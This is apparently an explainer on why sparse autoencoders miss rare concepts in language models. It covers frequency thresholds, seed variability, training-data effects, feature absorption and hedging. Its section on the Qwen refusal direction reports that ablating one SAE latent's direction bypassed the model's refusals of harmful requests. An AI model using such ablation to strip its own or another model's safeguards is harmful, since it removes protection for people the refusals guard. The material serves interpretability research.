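Public SAEs often come in widths from 16k (16,384 latents) to 1M (1,048,576 latents). Under the frequency rule, the widest SAE reaches concepts about 64 times rarer than the narrowest, because it has 64 times as many latents. If all the latents are live, a concept has an even chance of having a latent in the narrowest SAE if it appears about once in 16,000 tokens, and in the widest if it appears about once in a million.

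A concept that appears once in 50 million tokens is about 3,000 times too rare for the 16k SAE and still 48 times too rare for the 1M SAE. A search would probably fail at 16k, 65k, 262k and 1M. If the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of text, the concept appeared only about ten times in that text.

If a search for a concept fails in a 1M SAE, failures in 262k and 65k SAEs trained on the same text add very little evidence that the model lacks the concept. If each search had a 50% chance of failing through bad luck, independently of the others, all three would fail only one time in eight. But the three SAEs share a likely cause of failure, which is that the concept is rare in their training text. A concept that is too rare for the 1M SAE is also too rare for the narrower ones, so once the 1M search fails, the other two are almost certain to fail as well.

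Narrower SAEs are still worth searching for broad concepts, because a wider SAE may have replaced one general latent with many specific ones. For a rare concept, it is more useful to estimate how often the concept appears in the SAE's training text and compare that frequency with the number of live latents. If the frequency is far below the threshold, failing to find a latent for the concept is expected and provides almost no evidence about the language model.

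### Concepts that occupy many latents

Some concepts may need more than the single latent assumed so far, because they vary along several dimensions. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues call such a concept a feature manifold and ask what happens if common manifolds take latents that would otherwise go to rare concepts.

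They first trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct every point. But a point halfway between up and right needs two active latents at about 0.71 each, for a total activation of 1.41. A single latent pointing directly at it needs an activation of only 1, so the L1 penalty is lower. Adding more latents, each firing on a shorter arc, therefore kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens of them.

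Whether this starves rare concepts depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the *i*th most common feature be proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and let the loss from a feature with *n* latents be proportional to *n*^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra latents on the same feature keep paying off. If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary width *N*. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

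$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary 64 times as wide finds only about 18 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents were used to represent the manifold.

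Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this, and Michaud and colleagues say they have not settled the question. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of some Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own formula is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Either way, the estimate is uncertain, because latents may fire at different frequencies from the features themselves.

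Michaud and colleagues' estimates of β depend on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could vary in intensity, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. They consider this variation more realistic, and call the result probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

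If thousands of latents crowded onto one manifold, many of their decoder directions would be nearly identical. The researchers looked for such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs and did not find a large share of them. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, all those neighbours were dead. SAEs for an image model did contain many near-identical directions, but these could be duplicates.

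More recent work shows that real SAEs do spread continuous concepts over several latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, as reported in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* SAEs represented these manifolds with a mixture of latents, many of which responded to only part of the range and some of which overlapped. A search for a single temperature latent might therefore find only latents for particular ranges of temperature. This makes the first step of Michaud and colleagues' argument more plausible, but it does not show that continuous concepts use so many latents that too few remain for rare ones.

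### New and refined latents in wider SAEs

Even without manifolds, a wider SAE uses some of its extra latents on concepts that a narrower SAE already covers. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent in the 1M SAE corresponds to two latents in the 4M SAE and eleven in the 34M SAE. The two wider SAEs also have new latents, such as a group about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the 1M SAE.

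Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed SAE stitching to distinguish latents that add new information from those that refine what a narrower SAE already captures. They insert a latent from a wider SAE into the narrower one and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the narrower SAE lacked the information, and rise if it already had it, because the reconstruction then includes that information twice.

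They tested this on SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask on the same work, gives detailed counts for a pair with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the wider SAE, 657 latents had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 to every latent in the narrower one. Inserting these into the narrower SAE one at a time lowered the error in 628 cases, and inserting all of them together lowered it by almost 10%. The other 879 latents had a closer match in the narrower SAE, and 598 of them raised the error when inserted.

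One of the new latents fires on "make sure". The closest latents in the narrower SAE concern suggesting or noting, certainty, and protection, with cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.35. The narrower SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where the "make sure" latent fires than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The narrower SAE therefore failed to capture some of the information in those inputs, in addition to having no separate latent for "make sure".

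Bussmann and Leask estimate that about 35% of the latents in wider SAEs are new and 65% resemble latents in narrower SAEs. These percentages depend on their similarity cutoff of 0.7, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The same basic division appeared in a pair of Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 32k latents, so it isn't peculiar to GPT-2, although a cutoff of 0.4 worked better for that pair.

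The training loss can favor refinements of existing concepts over new concepts. Suppose an SAE has separate latents for "blue" and "square". A blue square activates both, which adds 2λ to the loss, while a dedicated "blue square" latent would add only λ. If λ is 0.1 and blue squares appear once in 1,000 tokens, the dedicated latent lowers the average loss by 0.0001. That is over 100 times the reduction from a new latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens. Leask and colleagues found latents in wider SAEs that resembled several latents in a narrower one. Their meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into parts, support the idea that many latents are combinations.

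A commenter on the post by Bussmann and Leask observed that any single SAE will split some features too finely and miss others that are too rare. The most useful dictionary might therefore combine latents from SAEs of several widths. Bussmann and Leask built such combinations and reached lower reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs with more latents, but the combined SAEs had a much higher L0, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

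### Differences between random seeds

Two SAEs of the same type and width, trained on the same activations, can learn different latents because training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and doesn't always find the lowest possible loss. If it did, the two SAEs should contain much the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7. SAEs with 131k latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For SAEs with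 32k latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 for accuracy. Its assigned partner in the run it was compared with had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something unrelated.

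The overlap varies greatly with the type of SAE and how researchers measure it. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 SAE of the same width. They compared only decoder directions and used ReLU SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in wider dictionaries and more after longer training. Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M. They chose training settings that maximised this score, and many latents could still fall below a cutoff of 0.7 with that average.

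Rare latents are the least consistent across training runs. In the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times per million. These groups had only 127 and 33 latents, respectively, but the average also rose steadily through the three groups in between. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, in which the rarest latents usually lacked a counterpart but some frequent ones did too.

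When a latent appears in only one of two SAE training runs, the other SAE may still represent the concept. It may have divided the same material differently, for example into latents for shapes and colours instead of coloured shapes. Bhalla and colleagues note that SAEs can also divide a continuous concept into different, equally valid sets of ranges. In one of the artificial tests by Song and colleagues, the SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. Each run recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77.

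Still, a latent missing from one run may appear in another, so researchers should search SAEs trained with several seeds before reporting a concept as missing. Comparing SAEs within Gemma Scope does not provide this check because its developers used the same seed for all of them, as they told Paulo and Belrose. A second seed is most likely to help with a concept near the frequency threshold, where small differences in training could decide whether it gets a latent. If the concept is 50 times too rare, another SAE of the same width trained on the same text will probably miss it too.

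## Concepts missing from the text the autoencoder was trained on

An SAE can lack a latent for a concept because the language model never learned the concept, so the model's activations contain no direction for an SAE to find. The direction may also exist in the model but be missing from the SAE because the SAE's training text contained no examples of the concept. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these causes for rare concepts, because their SAE text closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's own training text.

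In the formula from Michaud and colleagues, the benefit of a latent is proportional to how often its concept appears in the SAE's training text. If the concept never appears there, a latent for it has no benefit, and widening the dictionary does not help. When the concept appears in later inputs, the SAE has to reconstruct it from latents it learned for other purposes.

A direct test of concepts the model never learned would use an invented word or an event after the model's training cutoff. The test passages would have to describe the thing without naming it, because a linear probe could otherwise pick out the passages containing an invented name just from the model's representation of its letters. None of the experiments below ran such a test. Heindrich and colleagues asked about invented celebrities, but they were looking for latents that mark a question as unanswerable, not latents for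 the celebrities. The claim that an SAE cannot find what the model never learned therefore rests here on reasoning alone, but there is experimental evidence on concepts missing only from the SAE's training text.

### The refusal direction in Qwen

The best-controlled case concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues had identified a "refusal direction" in chat models. Removing it from the activations makes a model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs could express this known direction with a few latents.

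They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The SAEs were otherwise the same, each with 32,768 latents and a ReLU, and trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also wrapped each Pile passage in Qwen's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so that both SAEs saw the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation.

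| SAE's training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys | LmSys | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | LmSys | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| LmSys | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

Each SAE explained about six or seven points more of the variance on its own kind of text. But the Pile SAE still recovered 95% of the loss on chat text, so someone who saw only that figure would have little reason to suspect a problem with refusal.

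To compute the refusal direction, Kissane and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They used 64 pairs of instructions. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and subtracted the averages of the reconstructions. The decoder's offset cancels out, which leaves a weighted sum of decoder directions:

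$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Delta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

A latent with a large positive Δ fires more strongly on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, and a large negative Δ means the opposite. The LmSys SAE's version of the direction had a clearly higher cosine similarity to the true direction.

To measure how many latents each SAE needed to reconstruct the true refusal direction, the researchers took the *k* latents with the largest absolute Δ, refitted their weights to match that direction as closely as possible, and recorded the remaining error. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to get a lower error than a single latent from the LmSys SAE. Choosing latents by fit instead of Δ might have required fewer, because the Pile latent most similar to the refusal direction was not among that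 SAE's top three by Δ.

The top LmSys latents were also easier to connect with refusal. The first two fired on the chat-format tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal, and the third fired at the end of harmless requests. In the Pile SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of an assistant's reply, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers describe these interpretations as shallow.

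They also took the latent most similar to the refusal direction from each SAE and removed its decoder direction at every token and layer while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the LmSys latent's direction bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. They read some of the completions to check that the model still worked, but did not measure whether the intervention damaged its other abilities.

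The Pile latent seemed to represent references to harm in general. It often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains much writing about harm but very few harmful instructions, so the SAE learned the broader and more common concept. This fits the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. Unlike Anthropic's data, this comparison also isolates the effect of the SAE's training text, because the language model stayed the same.

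### Training text and checkpoint compared

Another possible explanation for the Pile SAE's failure is that refusal depends so heavily on chat fine-tuning that only an SAE trained on the chat model could capture it. Kissane and colleagues therefore trained two more SAEs on the base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using the same two datasets, and tested how well they reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction.

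The base-model SAE trained on LmSys reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and its best single latent was closer to that direction. For this task, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model checkpoint. Because the comparison covers only one direction, it doesn't show how well a base-model SAE reconstructs a chat model's activations in general.

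The study covers one small model and one SAE architecture, with one SAE for each combination of model and text. SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different latents, so a difference between two SAEs could be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The chat-model SAE trained on LmSys, the base-model SAE trained on LmSys and an SAE trained only on the users' instructions all reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model Pile SAE did. The instructions-only SAE did so with 100 million training tokens, a quarter as many.

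Evidence from other models is less complete. Krzyzanowski first noticed the problem in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where the refusal direction was also spread over many latents, but the team did not train an SAE on chat text for comparison. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes SAEs for Phi-3 Mini that were trained on instruction datasets and text generated by the model. According to Kissane and colleagues, matching the refusal direction there still took combinations of latents. Training on text with many instructions may therefore be necessary for a clean refusal latent, but not sufficient.

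The choice of training text seems to affect much more than refusal. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) compares SAEs with 12,288 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and counts a latent as matched if another SAE has a sufficiently similar decoder direction. About 55% of latents matched when two SAEs differed only in their seed. When they differed in training text, the figure ranged from 6%, for children's stories against a broad web collection, to 29%, for two broad collections. This was the author's first post on the subject, and the method lets several latents share one match, which inflates all the percentages. An unmatched latent also doesn't prove that the other SAE lacks the concept. Still, the drop from 55% to 29% is large for two collections that both cover a wide range of subjects.

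### An image class left out of training

Chat logs and web text differ in many ways at once. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed a single concept instead. They trained SAEs on the vectors that the image model DINOv3 produces for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained some SAEs on all ten classes and others without the tench, a freshwater fish.

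A linear classifier trained on DINOv3's vectors separated tench from the other nine classes almost without error. DINOv3 therefore represents tench clearly, and the concept was missing only from the SAE's training data.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for tench in both sets of SAEs. They ranked the latents by how well each one alone identified tench, using the F1 score, and combined the best ones, counting an image as tench only if every latent in the group fired. A latent that responds to several classes can still be useful in such a group, because few images of other classes will activate all the latents together. But each extra latent also excludes some tench images.

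| SAE type | F1 with tench in training | F1 without tench in training |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

One TopK latent reached 0.98 when the training data included tench. When it didn't, the best combination of latents reached 0.80, so the SAE could still express much of the concept without a dedicated latent.

For the ReLU SAE, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.61. Given 100 photographs of tench among many others, the combination would select about 65 images, of which 61 would show tench and 4 would not. It would miss the other 39 tench. Someone who examined only the selected images would probably conclude that the SAE had captured the concept, since almost all of them would be correct. Measuring how many tench it missed requires a set of labelled tench images.

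These scores probably overstate the SAEs' performance, because tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate and the researchers needed labelled tench images to choose the latents. In a related comparison, the best combinations scored 0.90 for TopK and 0.75 for ReLU, while a linear classifier on the original vectors scored 0.998. The comparison is uneven, since the classifier had more supervision and was scored on its own training images, but Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the latents make the concept harder to access than the original vectors do.

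The result also makes a failed search harder to interpret. A search for a single tench latent would probably have found nothing in the SAEs trained without tench, even though a group of latents could identify most of the fish. Nor does finding a group that works show that the concept was in the SAE's training data.

### Training an SAE on one domain

If an SAE misses a concept because its training text lacks it, the obvious remedy is to change the text. Suppose a disease appears once in 50 million tokens of web text, and only in medical passages, which make up 0.1% of the text. By the frequency rule, an SAE trained on all the text would need roughly 50 million live latents for an even chance of covering the disease. In the medical passages alone, the disease appears once in 50,000 tokens, so an SAE trained only on those passages might need just 50,000 or so live latents.

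In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width, and they also recovered more loss. A linear map from the original activation predicted reconstruction error less well for the medical SAEs, which suggests that they had left fewer linear features unlearned.

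The published examples of latents show the same difference. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while the examples from Gemma Scope on the same text included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". The labels were accurate in both sets but differed in whether they were about medicine. However, these examples were selected. Most of the training text was also exam questions in one format, so part of the gain in reconstruction may come from learning that format. The evidence doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that such SAEs can learn all the features a domain requires, because nobody has a complete list of those features.

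SAEs trained on specialised text perform worse on other text. In the Qwen study, the SAE trained on chat logs explained 74% of the variance on the Pile, against 81% for the SAE trained on the Pile, and its reconstructions raised the model's loss by more than twice as much. One of the Qwen researchers guessed that an SAE trained on very narrow text, with few concepts to learn, would use its spare latents on niche combinations of those concepts, though a smaller dictionary might help.

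A small domain may also supply too little text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs performed well with less data than researchers usually use, but that separate training runs found the same latents more reliably when given more data. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens of medical text could therefore reconstruct such text well and still contain many latents that a second run would not find.

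### Adapting a general SAE to rare concepts

Researchers can take an SAE trained on general text and continue training it on a chosen subject. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, call the result a specialised SAE. They use a few examples to find similar passages in a large body of text, then train the SAE on those passages. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of training text. Searching by meaning worked better than matching words, especially when the test text had a different format. Each experiment took under 12 hours on four graphics processors.

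The specialised physics SAE covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than an SAE trained further on general web text. To measure coverage, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output, then counted how many rare words appeared on at least one list. This measure is indirect, because a latent that promotes a word may not fire when the concept is present.

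Muhamed and colleagues ran a practical test on Marks's task of predicting professions from biographies. The classifier's training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They specialised SAEs for Pythia 70M on 8 million tokens, which they found using just five biographies, and then removed the latents responsible for the classifier's use of gender. They also cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their width, to imitate a dictionary missing many concepts, and repeated the procedure. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on its worst group out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

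| SAE | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4%. At full width, specialising raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but almost all of that advantage disappeared once the researchers retrained the classifier. In the reduced SAEs, the advantage remained above 31 points. So specialised training helped most where the general SAE lacked something. The test provides less evidence about rare concepts, since gender is not rare in biographies. The researchers also chose which latents to remove using labelled data in which gender and profession were independent, and a user facing this problem might not have such data.

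Further training on the right kind of text is not always enough, as Smith and colleagues found for harmful intent.

A milder option is oversampling, which keeps the general text and adds extra material on one subject. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for latents about biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the SAE with 34 million latents had few of them, and the most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more generally. After the researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the training mix, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts were specific to biological weapons, including one for modifying pathogens. The researchers give no counts and ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

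In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents to detect harmful prompts about biology. Oversampling improved the results on every test set except the one labelled "human". The other test sets were synthetic, like the added text, so some of the new latents may have captured the style of synthetic prompts as well as their subject. Neither report measures whether the SAE got worse on other subjects, which seems likely when the number of latents is fixed.

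### Choosing the text without knowing the concept

One objection to all these remedies is that researchers have to know what is missing before they can choose text that contains it, which removes much of the appeal of SAEs. Someone who already has good examples of a concept can simply train a linear probe instead.

The objection is strongest when the target is a single concept, and weaker when researchers know the domain but not the concepts within it. Nobody compiled LmSys to study refusal, and the Qwen researchers could have chosen it just because they wanted to understand a chat model. Anthropic's team chose the subject of biological weapons but did not specify which latents the SAE should learn. Muhamed and colleagues needed only five biographies to find their training text, although they acknowledge that unrepresentative examples could make the SAE miss relevant concepts or inherit the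 examples' biases.

Choosing training text from a particular domain doesn't help if a concept is rare in every domain or appears in an unexpected one. For example, a model's tendency to deceive its users might appear in so few ordinary conversations that even an SAE trained entirely on chat logs would have no latent for it.

Some methods try to avoid the choice. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss with a "tilted" one, which gives more weight to whatever the SAE currently reconstructs worst:

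$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

When *t* is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss. For four tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at *t* = 1 and nearly 5 at very large *t*. Training therefore concentrates on the badly reconstructed token without anyone having to specify what it represents. In a test on a tiny model with an SAE of only 64 latents, tilting reduced the largest errors and slightly raised the average error. Tilting also needs more computation and can make training unstable. It can't help with a concept that never appears in the text, because that concept produces no loss to weight more heavily.

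Before using an SAE on a new kind of text, researchers can look for signs of a mismatch by comparing its explained variance on that text and on text like its training data. In the Qwen study, the Pile SAE's explained variance dropped from 81% to 75% on chat text. That drop would have been a reason to look more closely, but researchers could not have told from it that refusal was the problem. Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but they now think this is much less likely to work. They suggest either training very wide SAEs on diverse text or finding ways to adapt existing ones to each new domain with little compute.

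## How one latent comes to mix several concepts

A search for a concept can mislead, because the strongest examples of the latent it finds may all fit the concept even though the latent also responds to something unrelated. Entanglement means that one latent responds to two or more separable concepts, or to a concept and a language together. Two concepts are separable if text can contain either one without the other.

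### Entangled latents and their look-alikes

A latent that fires on passages about violins and on passages about trumpets may represent a broader concept, musical instruments, in which case it should also fire on drums. A latent that fires on violins and on tax law is entangled, because no natural category contains just those two. A latent for blue squares represents a combination, so it does not fire on blue circles or red squares.

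A concept can also be split across several latents without any mixing. In one Gemma Scope SAE, *A is for Absorption* found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing a latent on passages that contain concept A, concept B, or both.

| Type of latent | A without B | B without A | A and B together | Further check |
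|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | Fires | Fires | Fires | Off for other things that resemble A and B |
| Broader concept | Fires | Fires | Fires | Also fires on other members of the category |
| Combination | Off | Off | Fires | Off for A with anything else in B's place |
| Part of a split concept A | Fires in some cases | Off | Fires in some cases | Another latent covers the remaining cases |

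Some splits are harder to notice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents in an SAE for Pythia 160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations raised the model's score for the same test word by a similar amount. Labels based on when these latents fire would miss how similar their effects are.

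### Why training rewards merging

Suppose two concepts always occur together and contribute perpendicular vectors **a** and **b**, each of length 1, so the activation is **a** + **b**. An SAE can reconstruct this activation with one latent for each concept, both firing at strength 1, or with a single merged latent that has decoder direction (**a** + **b**)/√2 and fires at strength √2.

| | Sum of activations (L1) | Active latents (L0) | Squared error |
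|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate latents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One merged latent | about 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

Merging the concepts into one latent lowers either sparsity penalty and frees a latent for something else. Because the concepts always occur together, nothing in the training data could lead the SAE to separate them.

If later text contains A alone, whether the merged latent fires depends on its threshold. With an encoder that points the same way as the decoder, **a** alone gives a value of about 0.71. A latent with a threshold of 0.5 fires and behaves as an entangled latent, while one with a threshold of 1 stays off and behaves as a combination. Both thresholds work equally well in training, where the value is always 1.41.

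Now let the concepts sometimes occur apart during training. Both are present on a fraction *p* of tokens, and each is present alone on a fraction *q*. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the average losses are

$$\text{separate: } 2\lambda(p+q) \qquad\qquad \text{merged: } \lambda(p+2q) + q$$

The extra *q* in the merged loss is reconstruction error. On a token with only A, the merged latent's best reconstruction is ½**a** + ½**b**, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. The error is the same on a token with only B. Merging therefore lowers the loss only if *q* is below λ*p*. With λ = 0.1, this means each concept must appear alone less than a tenth as often as the two appear together.

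A wider SAE can have latents for A, for B and for the pair. The loss is then λ(*p* + 2*q*), which is lower than with only the latents for A and B, no matter how often the concepts occur apart. This is the "blue square" case again. The latents for A and B stay off whenever both concepts are present, so neither covers all the cases its label suggests.

### Feature absorption

If one concept never occurs without the other, an SAE can represent both with one active latent instead of two, without adding a latent. Suppose the orthogonal unit vectors **a** and **b** represent "starts with S" and the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, its activation contains **a** + **b**, and an SAE with a separate latent for each concept would need both to be active. The SAE can instead give the "short" latent the direction of **a** + **b** and keep the "starts with S" latent off for that word. This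 reconstructs every S word perfectly with one active latent. The "starts with S" latent stays off for "short" if its encoder vector is **a** − **b**, which has a dot product of 1 with **a** and 0 with **a** + **b**.

*A is for Absorption* reproduced this with four perpendicular features, one present in 25% of the activations and the others in 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the rarer feature's latent also included the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent did not activate when both were present.

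The researchers then studied spelling in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". One 16k SAE at layer 3 has a "starts with S" latent with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Instead, a latent for "short" fires. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the similarity for the "starts with S" latent. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the residual stream.

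Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before zeroing it, zeroing no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent carries the first letter as well as the word.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely off and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The tests used spelling, which may be unusually prone to absorption because every specific word implies a first letter, so the results don't show how often absorption affects a concept such as sarcasm.

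### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features, and that narrower SAEs do this more. They call this feature hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

For example, suppose an SAE has a latent that fires at strength 1 whenever A is present, and no latent for B. B is present on half of the tokens with A and on 10% of the others. The decoder's offset can add 0.1**b** to every reconstruction, which matches the average amount of **b** on tokens without A. The best decoder direction for the A latent is then **a** + 0.4**b**, which brings the total **b** on tokens with A to 0.5, the average there. The average squared error on those tokens is 0.25, compared with 0.41 if the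 latent used **a** alone.

The 0.4 is how often B occurs with A minus how often it occurs without A. It would be zero if the two frequencies were equal, so hedging requires correlated features. If B were rarer when A is present, the amount would be negative, and steering with the A latent would push the model away from B.

Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models are too narrow and that the models' features are correlated. They suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than probes trained with labels, and they propose a modified Matryoshka SAE to reduce it. Changing an SAE's width alone is unlikely to solve both hedging and absorption, because widening it reduces hedging but increases absorption.

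An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few are allowed to be active on each token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on artificial data with an average of 11 features present at a time. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for common features were the most wrong. With too few active latents to represent every feature, the SAE reduces its error by mixing parts of the missing features into the active latents. As with hedging, it adds features that tend to occur together and subtracts those that tend to exclude each other. A smaller test found the same effect even with a slight shortage, where the true L0 was 2 and the SAE's was 1.8.

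At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. This suggests that an L0 slightly too high is safer than one too low, although sparser SAEs are easier to read. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. *A is for Absorption* found the highest F1 scores for first letters in Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The paper warns against treating these values as optimal, because the results differed between letters.

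### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues looked for mixing by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE was for GPT-2 Small and had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents" and rebuilt each direction as a sum of about four of them.

The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby had parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption would produce the first-letter parts, since a latent for a particular word also takes over representing its first letter. Other parts are less obvious, such as Californian cities in a latent for the Android operating system.

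To test whether a latent's meta-latents were informative, the researchers gave their labels to a language model and asked it to pick the latent's label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The wrong options came from random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough to choose correctly. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

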